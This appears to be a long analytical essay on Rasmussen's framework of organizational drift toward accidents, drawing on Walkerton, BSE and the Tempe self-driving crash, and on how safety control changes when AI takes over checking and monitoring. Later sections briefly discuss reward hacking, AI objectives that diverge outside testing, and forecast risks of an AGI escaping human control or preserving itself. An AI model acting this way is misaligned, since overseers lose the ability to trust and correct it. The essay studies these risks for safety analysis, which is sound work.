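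On 15 May the general manager switched on a second well. He learned that its new chlorinator was not yet in place, but let the well run without chlorine for four days. On 17 May a laboratory told him that samples from the system contained *E. coli*. When health officials called him, he withheld the results and assured them that the water was okay. He later had a log sheet altered to hide the missing chlorinator. The provincial environment ministry first heard about the laboratory's results on 20 May, when an employee called anonymously. The next day, health officials told residents to boil their water.

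| Prediction | What matched it at Walkerton |
|---|---|
| Decisions at every level affect safety, not only those of front-line workers | The province cut budgets, the regulator and local government supervised poorly, and operators worked unsafely |
| Accidents usually have several causes | Manure, heavy rain and the missing chlorine readings all contributed |
| Mismatches between levels can lead to an accident | The utility was supposed to check chlorine every day, and the foreman did not |
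| Levels lose touch partly because they get too little feedback | Few of the people involved could see how their decisions affected the safety of the water |
| Practice migrates under cost and effort gradients | The province saved money, and operators left out routine work |
| Practice can migrate at several levels at once | Funding, enforcement and daily work at the wells had all weakened |
| Defences erode gradually until some unusual event releases the accident | Some of the pressures went back 20 years before the rain came |

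Vicente and Christoffersen found close agreement between the framework's predictions and the Walkerton inquiry's findings. Some of it was almost guaranteed, because any 700-page report on a disaster will name more than one cause and criticize more than one organization. The prediction about feedback could more easily have failed, and the evidence on it is mixed. In support of it, operators did not know what was in the water, and provincial officials did not know what the operators were leaving out. But the inquiry also recorded that ministers were warned, before they cut the environment ministry's budget, that the cuts could increase risks to health, though they may have known nothing about Walkerton's wells.

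The evidence for migration is also less direct than it looks. If operators had been skipping chlorine readings for 20 years, their practice was bad throughout, but it was not necessarily getting worse, as migration requires. To show movement, a researcher would need accurate records from several dates, which are hard to get from a utility that falsified its log sheets.

### BSE

Cassano-Piché, Vicente and a colleague then tested the predictions on a slower disaster, the British epidemic of BSE, or "mad cow disease". This fatal brain disease spread among cattle through feed containing the remains of infected animals, and it later killed people who had eaten infected beef. Britain slaughtered 3.3 million cattle, and the economic losses were an estimated £3.7 billion. The researchers worked from the official inquiry report and a European Environment Agency account, and they too concluded that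 the events fitted the framework.

BSE differs from Walkerton in a way that matters for the theory, because in the late 1980s nobody had a reliable test for the agent that causes the disease. At Walkerton, a routine reading could have shown that the water was unsafe. The European Environment Agency points out that even policy makers who assumed BSE could harm people could not quantify the risk, and that no one knew which parts of a cow, if any, were free of infection.

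"Lack of feedback" therefore covers two quite different problems. One town needed its manager to pass on a laboratory report, while the British government needed research that did not yet exist. The prediction is loose if both cases count as confirming it.

The two tests also aren't fully independent of each other or of Rasmussen. Vicente worked on both, and Rasmussen commented on a draft of the Walkerton paper. Waterson and colleagues list later studies in which other researchers applied the predictions to policing, emergency response and accidents involving young drivers. A theory that fits all of these is either very general or easy to satisfy, and the individual cases don't show which.

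### Counting causes by level

To look beyond individual cases, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2019) pooled 20 AcciMap studies in *What do applications of systems thinking accident analysis methods tell us about accident causation?* and listed how many contributing factors each study had placed at each level. Sixteen of the studies used the standard six levels, and the averages in the last column come from those counts.

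| Level | Walkerton | BSE | Average of 16 maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | 4 | 6 | 3.2 |
| Regulators and associations | 7 | 17 | 5.1 |
| Local government and company management | 4 | 5 | 6.7 |
| Technical and operational management | 3 | 3 | 7.4 |
| Events and actions | 11 | 9 | 13.4 |
| Equipment and surroundings | 4 | 6 | 8.1 |

Half of the factors in the BSE map and a third of those in the Walkerton map belong to government and regulators, compared with less than a fifth on the average map. So the two best-known tests use accidents in which the upper levels were unusually prominent, or at least unusually well documented. Both tests followed large public inquiries, and analysts can only map what investigators wrote down. Hulme and colleagues recommend better incident reporting systems.

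Three of the sixteen maps have no factors at the government level. They cover a train derailment in Cumbria, an off-road vehicle rollover in Australia, and a set of outdoor recreation incidents. Taken at face value, these maps count against the prediction that decisions at every level affect safety. A defender can always answer that the investigators did not look high enough, and may be right, but then it's hard to say what evidence would count against the prediction.

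A larger synthesis, *The big picture on accident causation* (Salmon, Hulme and colleagues, 2020), merged 23 published AcciMap analyses into a single map of 5,587 contributory factors, sorted into 79 types. It found that a common set of factors contributes to major accidents across industries. Factors that researchers used to associate only with front-line operators also appeared at several higher levels. This supports one of Rasmussen's main claims, since a manager or an official can presumably misjudge a risk just as a driver can.

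The total of 5,587 factors works out at about 243 per analysis, whereas Hulme and colleagues counted an average of 40 per map. Most likely, some analyses pool many incidents (one of the outdoor recreation studies covers 1,014) and the synthesis counts a factor each time it occurs. If so, a large part of the total may come from minor injuries and near misses instead of disasters. The similarity between industries may also come partly from the analysts. They use the same six levels, and repeated trials of the method have found that they often disagree about where to place factors.

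### What accidents alone cannot reveal

All of these studies start with something that went wrong, so we can't tell from them how many organizations moved the same way without an accident, and that can make a very large difference.

Suppose a country has 1,000 water utilities. Ten have an outbreak, and nine of those ten had been cutting corners under cost pressure. If only 99 of the other 990 had been cutting corners, then 9 of 108 corner-cutters had an outbreak (about 8%), compared with 1 of 892 careful utilities (about 0.1%), so cutting corners would greatly increase the risk. But if 891 of the other 990 had been cutting corners, the rates would be 9 of 900 and 1 of 100, both 1%, and cutting corners would make no difference. A researcher who studies only the ten outbreaks can't distinguish these cases, because nine of the ten utilities had been cutting corners in both.

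The numbers are invented, and skipping chlorine checks is obviously risky. The problem is worse for causes near the top of a map, such as budget cuts. Most governments cut some budgets in most decades, so many accidents will have a budget cut in their history whether or not it contributed.

Thoroman, Salmon and Goode (2020) made a partial comparison in *Applying AcciMap to test the common cause hypothesis using aviation near misses*. They mapped 16 serious near misses from reports by France's civil aviation investigators, including both the factors that had protected people and those that had endangered them. The results broadly supported the idea that the same kinds of factors lie behind near misses and accidents, though the protective and harmful factors may interact differently in each.

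If that is right, a list of the factors present in an organization is of little use for judging whether it is heading for an accident. Thoroman and colleagues also had no ordinary flights to compare with the near misses. The framework makes claims about everyday work, but tests of it have mostly left out work that ends normally.

### Measuring pressure directly

Researchers can test part of the theory without an accident by measuring whether people follow a safety rule less often under pressure. Hand washing in hospitals is a good case because the rule is clear, the occasions are frequent, and skipping it has no immediate visible effect.

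Dai, Milkman and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Time at Work and Time off From Work*, used data on 4,157 caregivers in 35 hospitals, who had more than 13.7 million opportunities to clean their hands. Units on the soap and sanitizer dispensers read the badges that staff wore, according to Newswise's *Hospital workers wash hands less frequently toward end of shift, study finds*, so the researchers did not have to rely on self-reports. About two thirds of the caregivers were nurses, and 4% were physicians.

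Caregivers' hand-hygiene compliance fell by an estimated 8.7 percentage points from the beginning to the end of a typical 12-hour shift. PSNet's *The impact of time at work and time off from work* (2015), a summary on a US government patient safety site, gives the plain averages as about 43% in the first hour and 35% in the last, a relative drop of roughly a fifth. The fall was steeper when the work was more intense. Compliance recovered after a longer break between shifts, and recovered more in people who had finished their previous shift with low compliance. Both the decline and the recovery were larger for people who had worked more hours in the preceding week.

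Caregivers were not randomly assigned to long or short shifts, and their tasks at the end of a day may differ from those at the beginning. But changing tasks would not easily explain why rest helps, or why it helps more after a heavy week, whereas fatigue explains the whole pattern. This is good evidence that an effort gradient exists and is strong enough to matter within hours.

The decline within shifts is much weaker evidence for migration. In Rasmussen's model, today's shortcut becomes the starting point for tomorrow's, whereas these caregivers partly recovered when they rested. Compliance could fall 8.7 points during every shift for ten years without bringing the hospital any closer to its safety boundary. To find migration, researchers would have to check whether compliance in the *first* hour falls from year to year, and whether it falls faster in understaffed hospitals. Even when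 caregivers were fresh, they followed the rule at only 43% of opportunities. That could be the result of years of migration, or staff may never have followed the rule much better.

The study also measures workload, not money. Saving money on staff makes the remaining workers' shifts more intense, but Dai and colleagues did not trace a budget cut through to its effect on handwashing. Laboratory experiments support another part of the mechanism by showing that people who know of near misses tend to choose riskier options. Connecting these findings would require a record of one organization's practice over several years, made before anyone knew the outcome.

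### Hindsight

Investigators work backwards from the deaths. Once they know that people drank contaminated water, every earlier saving looks like a step toward the outbreak, and they have little reason to record the savings that did no harm.

What an accident account records also depends on who writes it. Ali (2004), in *A socio-ecological autopsy of the E. coli O157:H7 outbreak in Walkerton, Ontario*, observes that official public health investigations tend to treat the social and political background of such disasters as outside their scope. Popular accounts instead concentrate on particular people and politicians and play down ecological factors. An AcciMap drawn from either kind of account would have the same gaps. The Walkerton inquiry was broader than most, which is partly why researchers chose it.

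Rasmussen's complaint that investigators can always find a violation applies to his own theory. An analyst who looks for cost pressure in a failed company's history will always find some, because every company has it.

Vicente and Christoffersen wrote their predictions down first, but this removes only some of the freedom, because researchers still choose the accident and decide what counts as a match. A stricter test would give analysts the records of several utilities with the outcomes removed and ask them to identify which utilities later poisoned their customers. If the analysts did no better than chance, the framework might still describe accidents well, but it would be of little use for preventing them.

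### Can anything refute it?

The migration thesis is difficult to refute because only an accident shows for certain where the safety boundary is. If a company has an accident, its practice had crossed the boundary. If it has none, either its practice has not reached the boundary yet or a counter gradient is holding it back. A sceptic can reasonably ask what safety record would contradict the thesis.

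The best answer is that designers sometimes define the limits in advance, such as how often staff must test each barrier, so researchers could test the migration thesis without waiting for anyone to be hurt. They could record how late the tests run at 50 chemical plants over five years, and compare plants whose budgets shrank with plants whose budgets did not. They would also have to measure inspections and other counter pressures separately, so that nobody could use these afterwards to explain away an unfavorable result. If inspection was about equal and tests ran no later at the plants whose budgets shrank, that would be strong evidence against the thesis.

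The answer works less well for a hospital ward or a government ministry, where no designer wrote the limits down. The objection mostly stands in such organizations, and the boundary is better treated as a useful metaphor than as something a researcher could locate.

High-reliability organizations seem to be the obvious counterexample. Aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres do hazardous work under pressure, apparently for decades, without drifting into disaster. Cook and Rasmussen answer that these organizations keep the movements of their operating point small. Unless someone measures those movements independently, it is easy to make the theory fit a contrary case in this way.

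But the counterexample also has a weakness, because researchers choose high-reliability organizations for their success, just as they choose Walkerton for its failure. These organizations' clean records may also be partly due to luck. The political scientist Scott Sagan collected a long series of near-disasters in the handling of US nuclear weapons. None led to a nuclear explosion, but the record alone does not show whether the system was robust or lucky.

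It's also unclear whether other organizations can copy the practices. *Safety III* (2026) notes that, outside a few targeted areas, health care has made only limited progress against preventable harm since a well-known 1999 US report. It counts high-reliability practices among the current approaches and proposes an alternative based on systems theory. The slow progress is a reason not to assume that practices that keep an aircraft carrier safe would also hold back migration in a hospital. It doesn't prove that the practices fail, because hospitals may have adopted them only in part.

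### Power, culture and lies

One objection is that a control diagram makes a conflict of interests look like a problem of poor information. The gradients in Rasmussen's diagram are impersonal, but particular people set budgets, usually knowing who will gain and who will bear the risk. The people who drink the water or eat the beef have little say. Ontario's ministers, for example, had received warnings about their cuts. In Britain, one ministry was responsible for both the farming industry and food safety, and the government dissolved it after the BSE crisis.

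Rasmussen took conflict into account. His question about commitment and his conflict maps let an analyst record that a ministry served two groups with opposed interests. But the analyst needs political science to explain which group will win, or why a minister who hears a warning goes ahead anyway, and Rasmussen would probably have agreed.

The framework also explains little about culture. It can represent a safety campaign as a push away from the boundary, but it doesn't show much about how a group changes its mind about what counts as danger. Vaughan's account of the *Challenger* launch depends on such a change, in which engineers came to regard damage as normal.

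The framework also has to account for deliberate wrongdoing. At the Walkerton inquiry, the provincial government's representatives argued that the water utility or its manager was solely responsible for the outbreak. Leveson and colleagues think studying the whole control structure explains far more than blaming the manager and the foreman. The dates suggest that both sides had a point. The manager learned of the *E. coli* on 17 May, and the warning to boil water came on 21 May, so his silence may have delayed the warning by up to four days while people kept drinking the water. But the bacteria had been entering the system since about 12 May, before he had any laboratory result to hide.

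He was also able to hide it for so long because health officials relied on him to tell them whether the water was safe. Rasmussen's remark about the measuring channel applies here. If the person under supervision is also the main source of information about the work, supervision fails as soon as that person lies. This is a good reason to think that punishing the manager would not have been enough.

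The framework leaves open why he lied. Leveson and colleagues give two reasons: he did not want to reveal that he had run a well without chlorine, and he did not understand that *E. coli* in the water could kill people. The second is a matter of competence, which the framework covers, but the first does not seem to be. The employee who called the ministry worked for the same utility under the same budget and did the opposite. That difference is hard to explain with any theory about pressures on organizations, and an account of the outbreak that omits it is incomplete.

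### Adaptation that makes work safer

People who depart from procedure often prevent accidents. The health officials at Walkerton issued their warning before their own water samples had come back, and waiting would have left more people drinking the water. If adaptation is as likely to help as to harm, Rasmussen was wrong to model it as movement toward the safety boundary.

Rasmussen valued operators' ability to improvise and never thought all adaptation was harmful. *Designing System Reforms* fairly states the narrower thesis that migration causes accidents when changes in working practice erode existing controls. Even if helpful and harmful variations are equally common, the gradients push work toward the cheap and easy ones, whatever their effect on safety.

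Trotter, Salmon and Lenne (2014), in *Impromaps*, tested whether the framework also applies when improvisation turns out well. They adapted the AcciMap to two incidents in which people had improvised in safety-critical situations, and found influences at every level of both systems, as the framework predicts. They concluded that the method suits good outcomes as well as bad ones. This answers the criticism that the framework can only describe failure. But if the same predictions hold for a successful improvisation and for a disaster, a manager can't tell which to expect from the fact that a system meets them.

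### The parts that readers left out

Some of the criticism may address only part of the theory. In *Jens Rasmussen's risk management framework*, Lintern (2020) argues that most people who cite Rasmussen treat one element, such as the hierarchy or the AcciMap, as the whole. As a result, they read the framework as normative, meaning that it sets out how a system ought to work and treats departures as faults. Lintern considers it *formative*, meaning that it describes what the work makes possible and what limits it, and leaves people to decide how to act within those limits.

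The elements Lintern thinks readers have neglected are mostly design tools. One is work domain analysis, which describes a system's purposes and the physical means it has, without assuming any particular procedure. For a water utility, it would describe how wells, chlorine and pipes together keep the water safe, whoever is on duty. Another is the ecological information system, a display that shows people how close they are to the limits of safe operation. At Walkerton, such a display might have compared the chlorine being added with the chlorine left in the water, so that an operator could see the margin shrinking without a special trip to the well.

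The Walkerton and BSE studies and the pooled AcciMaps are evidence about whether Rasmussen explained accidents correctly, but not about whether his remedy works. He proposed making the boundary visible and helping people cope near it. Researchers could test this remedy by giving some operators a display that shows the boundary and others a conventional one, then comparing how soon each group notices trouble. Lintern set out to describe the neglected ideas, not to evaluate them, and asks only for a serious assessment.

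Other researchers want to change the framework itself. In *Complexity theory in accident causation*, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues used AcciMaps to look for the main principles of systems thinking in 11 catastrophes. They found signs of these principles but doubted whether AcciMap was adequate for the task. In *Reimagining Rasmussen's risk management framework*, Salmon and Read (2025) told an ergonomics conference that the framework is arguably the field's most popular model of safety and risk, but that it is nearly thirty years old and there are questions about whether it suits present-day systems. They presented a revised and extended version. This revision comes from within the tradition, since Salmon co-wrote many of the AcciMap studies.

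Rasmussen's account of cost pressure still largely applies, but his control hierarchy is more likely to be outdated because he designed it for organizations in which people made nearly all the decisions. Hulme and colleagues warned in their 2019 review that advanced automation, artificial intelligence and robotics would probably expose further flaws in the methods based on the hierarchy.

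## What changes in the control hierarchy when functions pass to AI?

Rasmussen drew his control hierarchy with people at every level and a dangerous physical process at the bottom. An AI system can enter it in four places:

- It can be part of the hazardous process. A company testing a self-driving car has to keep the car under control, as a chemical plant has to control a tank of gas.
- It can do the job of a front-line worker, such as driving the car or closing a valve when the pressure rises, within limits that other people set.
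- It can be a controller at a higher level. Software might schedule the tests of a plant's safety barriers, or decide which families a ministry investigates for fraud.
- It can be the channel that reports upward, if it reads logs and incident reports and summarizes them for managers.

When an AI acts as a higher-level controller, its mistakes affect everyone whose limits it sets, whereas an AI worker's mistake may affect only one job. Mistakes in reporting are probably the hardest to notice, because managers normally rely on reports to learn about mistakes. One AI system can also occupy two positions in the hierarchy. A self-driving car does a driver's job, and it is also the hazard that the person behind the wheel has to be ready to stop.

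### One firm delegates three functions

Suppose a firm maintains pipes at chemical plants and does 1,000 jobs a month. Before a pipe is opened, a planner walks to it and writes an isolation plan, which lists the valves technicians must lock shut so that nothing can flow into the section they are working on. A supervisor checks the plan on site and approves it. During the work, a safety officer visits one job in ten and compares the locked valves with the actual pipes. Managers use a monthly report based on these visits to decide how many people they need.

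The firm first delegates drafting. An AI system writes the plans from the plant's drawings, and supervisors still check each plan on site. The firm loses some of the corrections planners used to make when they found mistakes in the drawings, but the control loop is otherwise intact.

Next, the firm delegates approval to a second AI system, which compares each plan with the drawings and recommends whether to approve it. A supervisor still has to confirm every recommendation. But the recommendations are nearly always right, so the firm decides that one supervisor can confirm about 50 a day from a desk.

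Finally, the firm delegates monitoring. A third AI system compares the technicians' job records with the plans and drawings, then drafts the monthly report. The safety officer signs the report and stops visiting jobs.

| Stage | Check before the work | Check during the work | Basis of the managers' report |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | Planner and supervisor, on site | Safety officer, on site | Site visits |
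| AI drafts plans | Supervisor, on site | Safety officer, on site | Site visits |
| AI also checks plans | AI, from drawings | Safety officer, on site | Site visits |
| AI also monitors | AI, from drawings | AI, from job records and drawings | Job records and drawings |

Suppose ten of the 1,000 drafts contain a dangerous mistake, whether a planner or the AI system writes them. Five are slips, such as a wrong valve number. The other five follow drawings that leave out a pipe somebody added later. Supervisors on site catch nine in ten mistakes of either kind, so one dangerous plan a month gets through. The safety officer finds a tenth of the plans that get through, so managers who multiply the officer's count by ten get the right total on average.

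The AI checker also catches nine in ten slips, but it uses the same drawings as the drafting system, so it catches none of the mistakes that come from the drawings. Dangerous plans rise from 1 to 5.5 a month. Managers can discover the rise as long as the safety officer keeps visiting, because the officer now finds a dangerous plan about every two months instead of every ten. Once the monitoring system replaces the visits, it can detect only the slips, so the report shows 0.5 dangerous plans a month. That is half as many as before the firm used AI, but the true figure is still 5.5.

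Delegating approval therefore made the work more dangerous, while delegating monitoring only hid the danger. A better drafting system would not have solved the problem. Even if it never made a slip, there would still be five dangerous plans a month, and the report would show none of them.

The numbers are invented, and the example understates one advantage of AI. The monitoring system reads all 1,000 job records, whereas the officer visited only 100 jobs, so the system should be better at catching mistakes that appear in the records. Technicians also still see the pipes, and some will notice one that is missing from the drawing. But managers will hear about it only if the technician writes it down and the monitoring system includes it in the report. Managers no longer have a view of the work that is independent of the drawings.

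### Why rating each tool misses this

Engineers often describe automation with a ten-point scale from fully manual to fully automatic. At level 5, the computer carries out its own suggestion if a person approves. All three of the firm's AI systems are at level 5, since a supervisor confirms each plan and the safety officer signs each report. An assessor who rated each new tool would have recorded level 5 every time, even though the firm stopped its site visits over the same period.

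*Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* (2023) criticizes the scale as "dyadic", meaning that it considers only one person and one machine doing one narrow task. Much dangerous work isn't like that. The paper cites Edwin Hutchins's study of navigation on a US Navy ship, where plotting the ship's position took ten people and their instruments, and none of them determined its progress alone. A rating for one navigator and one instrument would be little help in judging whether the ship was on course.

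The scale also assumes that a person who can approve or reject a suggestion is able to judge it. Go and chess grandmasters have sometimes been unable to tell in time whether a computer's move was brilliant or a mistake. The more capable an AI system is, the more often its supervisors may be unable to judge its suggestions, and their approval then adds little safety. The scale is still useful for studying individual operators. Research based on it has shown that people who only supervise automation struggle to notice that it has failed and to work out why.

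Standard risk formulas have a similar gap. They list possible accidents, with the likelihood and consequences of each. In *The Missing Variable*, Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025) reviewed the methods in use and found no formula that included how well an AI system, its operators and the organization fit together. They propose including this fit as a number between 0 and 2, where values below 1 lower the risk estimate and values above 1 raise it.

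The proposal's example is a ship taking on liquid hydrogen as fuel, with an AI system that predicts whether leaking gas will become flammable within 200 seconds. If engineers add equipment to monitor the AI system, the standard formula typically shows a lower risk, and assessors can easily overlook whether the operators have been trained. Under the proposal, they at least have to check. But the example is qualitative, and if the new number works as a simple multiplier, it can at most double a risk, whereas dangerous plans at the maintenance firm rose more than fivefold.

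### The crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software was driving, and an operator behind the wheel was supposed to watch it and take over in an emergency. Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one in October 2017. The car's rating on the automation scale is the same before and after that change, because the scale measures how the software shares the task with a person, regardless of how many people are watching.

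Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, reanalysed the crash using 48 investigation documents, company reviews and press reports. The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. But it kept reclassifying her, from vehicle to bicycle to "other", and after each change it could no longer use her earlier movement to predict her path.

The software identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg. Uber's engineers had programmed it to wait one second before reacting, in case of a false alarm. It alerted the operator 0.2 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 39 mph and was about 3.5 metres from Herzberg. Even then, the software did not brake hard, because Uber had left it to the operator to respond when a crash was already imminent. The operator had been looking away from the road for about a third of the drive,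 and she braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The one-second delay resembles the shortcuts that Rasmussen described. It made the ride smoother, and Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Engineers made this trade-off once, in software, whereas a crew of human drivers might have become slower to brake over several years, each to a different degree.

Macrae sorts the sources of risk into five domains:

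- Structural risks come from how the parts interact. For example, a wrong classification prevented the car from predicting a path, which in turn delayed its response.
- Organizational risks include the missing second operator and the lack of any routine check on whether operators were paying attention. Uber also had no safety management system for its tests.
- Technological risks come from what the equipment can and cannot do. Uber had not designed the software to expect pedestrians to cross away from a crossing.
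- Epistemic risks come from how people build up knowledge of a system, or stay ignorant of it.
- Cultural risks come from shared values and habits.

Macrae calls this framework provisional because it is based on one crash. Its name, SOTEC, comes from the initials of the five domains. A later paper, *Applying the “SOTEC” framework of sociotechnical risk analysis*, applies it to a robot swarm under development for a public cloakroom, so analysts can also use it before anything has gone wrong.

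Stanton, Salmon and colleagues drew an AcciMap of the crash in *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis* before the official investigation had finished. The map has eight levels instead of the usual six, with national committees and international influences at the top. It includes 19 people and organizations and 39 decisions, actions and events.

Near the top of the control hierarchy, there was no international or national standard for testing automated cars. Uber had planned to test in California, but regulators there revoked its cars' registrations in a dispute over permits, and Arizona's governor then encouraged the company to test in his state. At the level of daily work, Uber had each operator watch the road for an eight-hour shift while also making notes about the car on a tablet. The researchers' 21 possible recommendations include requiring permits for road tests, leaving the manufacturer's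 emergency braking switched on, and having two operators take turns watching the road.

Stanton and colleagues compared eight methods of accident analysis, and AcciMap came out best. The ranking is limited evidence in AcciMap's favor, because they judged the methods partly against Rasmussen's own principles and rated practicality themselves. They also found that AcciMap does not cover migration, because it shows a system at a single point in time. It is better at showing how Uber ran its tests on the night of the crash than how the company came to run them that way.

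Prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes her as a "moral crumple zone", researcher Madeleine Elish's term for a person who absorbs the blame when a larger system fails. She was partly to blame, since records indicate her phone was streaming a television show. But Uber had given her a task people are known to do badly, and it had removed the colleague who might have told her to put the phone away.

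### The controller questions applied to AI

The maintenance firm could have found some of its problems in advance by asking Rasmussen's questions about a controller's objectives, information, competence and commitment. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) gives a similar list, based on Leveson's work, that applies to both people and machines. Every controller needs a goal, a way to act on the process, a way to observe it, and a model of how it works.

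The firm's AI checker is meant to approve safe plans and reject the others. If its developers trained it on supervisors' past decisions to approve or reject plans, it would have learned to approve what supervisors approved, including when they were in a hurry. If the supervisors' standards had slipped over the years, the firm would have made the lower standard official without anybody deciding to.

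The firm most needed to ask about information, because the checker can use only what the firm has connected it to. It has access to the drawings but not the pipes, whereas a supervisor who doubts a drawing can go and look at the pipes.

An AI system's competence is harder to judge than a person's. A supervisor who can read a complicated drawing can almost certainly read a simple one, but an AI system that handles hard cases may fail on one that looks easy to people. *Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk* (Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen, 2025) points out that a model can also get worse as conditions move away from those in its training data. The paper adds that industrial data usually contain many examples of normal operation and few of accidents, so a system may have learned least about the situations that matter most.

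Dobbe's list has no separate item for commitment. For people, commitment is mostly a question of resources and incentives. An AI system has no bonus to earn or career to plan, so it lacks some of the usual reasons to put output first. But its training may have given it an objective that differs from the one in its instructions, and it may follow those instructions in every test yet depart from them in an untested situation. Assessing its commitment therefore means asking whether it is actually pursuing the goal the firm gave it.

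Dobbe uses the conditions to explain a Dutch scandal in which authorities used a system that classified people by risk and wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud. Many families fell into debt, and some lost their homes. The system used illegitimate inputs, had no model of what an accusation would do to a family, and its goals included no safeguards. Dobbe argues that including the families' finances and health in the model would have exposed the danger and the need for a proper way to appeal. The case also shows that an AI controller high in the control hierarchy can harm far more families than a biased caseworker, who would have affected only those in one set of files.

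### Which assumptions about people still hold?

Rasmussen's effort gradient depends on people preferring easier work. Software does not tire over a long shift, as hospital staff seemed to in Dai and colleagues' study, but it can take shortcuts for other reasons. If developers reward an AI system for finishing tasks, it may learn to make them look finished without doing the work. The cost gradient still applies in full, because managers can save money by choosing a cheaper model or running fewer checks. The effort gradient also still affects the people who remain, such as a supervisor who must confirm 50 recommendations a day.

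People in the same trade also share training, which helps them anticipate each other. Field studies of hospitals, emergency services and military crews have found that colleagues step into each other's roles when needed, according to *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings*. They can do this because they pay attention to each other's work while doing their own. A technician can often guess what a supervisor would miss, but has a much harder time guessing what an AI system would miss. The system, in turn, may have no information about what the technician already knows.

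Migration can happen faster when functions pass to AI. Practice among people usually changes in small steps, which gives others some chance to notice, but a software update can change overnight how a firm checks every plan. Frequent updates could therefore make an otherwise careful firm unstable in Cook and Rasmussen's sense. An automated system can also warn people too late for them to act. In Tempe, the operator had a fifth of a second between the alarm and the impact, so she could not have used the warning even if she had been watching the road.

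The largest change may be to defence in depth. The one-in-a-million figure for three barriers holds only if they fail independently, which three copies of one AI model don't do. Suppose each copy misses one fault in a hundred, and a tenth of the faults that one copy misses are missed by every copy. Then all three miss about one fault in a thousand, a thousand times as many as three independent barriers would. If the copies all miss the same faults, the second and third catch nothing that the first missed.

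Human checkers also share blind spots, particularly if they trained together or use the same drawings, so a fair comparison would have to measure shared blind spots in both people and AI. Copies of a model also have a clear advantage, because a developer can correct all of them at once, while a supervisor may learn from a mistake that other supervisors never hear about.

Accountability carries over least when a function passes to AI. A company can discipline a supervisor and a court can punish a director, and that prospect gives people a reason to be careful. Nobody can usefully discipline or punish an AI system, so responsibility tends to move to the nearest person. Kroll and colleagues give the example of a medical chatbot that recommends a dangerous combination of drugs, where the blame falls on the nurse who was supposed to catch the error. The hospital may count on the nurse as a safeguard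 even though the arrangement mainly determines who is blamed.

### AI as a safety barrier

Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen, of the Norwegian energy company Equinor, want companies to assess AI with the methods they already use to prevent major accidents. They describe three roles an AI system can have. It can be a technical barrier, for example by shutting down equipment when an accident is starting. It can influence how well a technical barrier works, by monitoring the barrier's condition. Or it can influence how well people carry out a safety-critical task, for example by diagnosing the state of a plant when alarms flood the control room.

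Companies can get these roles wrong in several ways. The model may have problems, such as poor training data. Its users may trust it too much or reject it. The organization may leave responsibilities unclear or let operators lose skills they no longer practise. Ringstad and colleagues also criticize other approaches for assuming that human oversight is possible and treating it as the final barrier.

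The scheme's main strength is that it ties the assessment to a particular plant. A benchmark score is weak evidence of whether a monitoring system would notice a stuck valve on one platform, whereas a barrier analysis has to cover that valve. The scheme also inherits the rule that technical barriers should be as independent as practicable. If the same AI model monitors a barrier and advises the operators who would respond if that barrier failed, one error could weaken both defences. Analysts who assess each role separately could miss this, just as an assessor could miss it by rating the maintenance firm's tools one at a time.

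Ringstad and colleagues describe their scheme as the fundamental building blocks and say that practical tools are still to come. They report no trials. They say the scheme does not solve the problem of AI systems that keep learning after a company has approved them. Conventional software continues to perform as it did when engineers tested it, so one approval can last for years. Because a learning system can change, they recommend assessing it throughout its life.

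### Studies of systems that do not exist yet

Other researchers have tried to find the risks of much more capable AI before anyone builds it. In *Forecasting emergent risks in advanced AI systems*, McLean, King and colleagues (2023) imagined a system called MILTON that manages all road transport in one Australian state in about 2050. MILTON is an artificial general intelligence, meaning it can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. It controls driverless cars, signs and surveillance, and deals with police, drivers and the media. It therefore fills several roles in the control hierarchy: a high-level controller, many of the front-line workers and most of the reporting channel.

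The researchers listed five main tasks, 33 people, organizations and machines, and 41 kinds of information that pass between them. Humans monitor only one of the five tasks, managing MILTON itself. The researchers then took each link in turn and asked what would happen if the information did not arrive. If crash data did not reach MILTON, for example, it could not identify what was making a road dangerous.

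The analysts identified 363 risks this way, 141 from broken links between tasks and 222 from broken links between MILTON and others. About half (183) concerned safety and 132 concerned efficiency, with some counted under both. They linked 73 to poor public relations, which could lead the public to reject the system. Twenty-one were risks that MILTON would remove itself from human control, and three were risks of self-preservation.

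These counts do not show that loss of control is a minor part of the danger, because the method looks for harm that follows when information is missing. It is likely to miss a system that has all the information it needs and uses it against its owners' wishes, since no link is broken. The counts also give a trivial risk the same weight as a catastrophic one, and one analyst did most of the link-breaking before colleagues reviewed it. The study is more convincing as a list of information that people and machines would need to exchange.

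In *When tomorrow comes*, Salmon, McLean and colleagues (2024) studied an imagined uncrewed combat aircraft controlled by an artificial general intelligence. They broke links in the same way and also removed parts of the system. The risks they found fell into five categories: poor performance, misaligned goals, superintelligence, too much control, and enfeeblement, in which people lose abilities because they rely on the machine.

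They concluded that existing processes for designing defence equipment could handle most performance risks, but that risks from misaligned goals or superintelligence were new to conventional safety management. For the risks beyond performance, they called for new controls on AI developers, within the AI itself and in the wider system.

### Is the AI itself a hazard?

Kroll and colleagues would object to the premise of these studies. They argue that AI developers are ignoring what other industries learned from disasters: organizations underestimate risk, reward growth over safety, rush, suppress bad news, assume that safe components make a safe system, and push responsibility down to operators. In their view, most work on AI safety tries to improve the model through training, filters and benchmarks. They question whether a safety test is useful if a company's leaders routinely release products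 that fail it.

One example is Silicon Valley Bank. The bank's stress test showed that a rise in interest rates would endanger it, and its risk department responded by changing the model's assumptions. About two and a half years later, losses tied to rising rates set off the run that destroyed the bank. Improving the original test would not have helped, because its result was correct. An AI company could treat an unwelcome safety evaluation the same way.

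This part of Kroll and colleagues' case is strong, and the Tempe crash supports it. Better software might have saved Herzberg, but so might a second operator, a rule about testing or a manager responsible for safety. But they go further and "reject questions of risk 'from AI,'" whether that means AI as a disaster in itself or hypothetical future inventions. They think these questions distract from how risk arises when people, organizations and technology interact in real systems.

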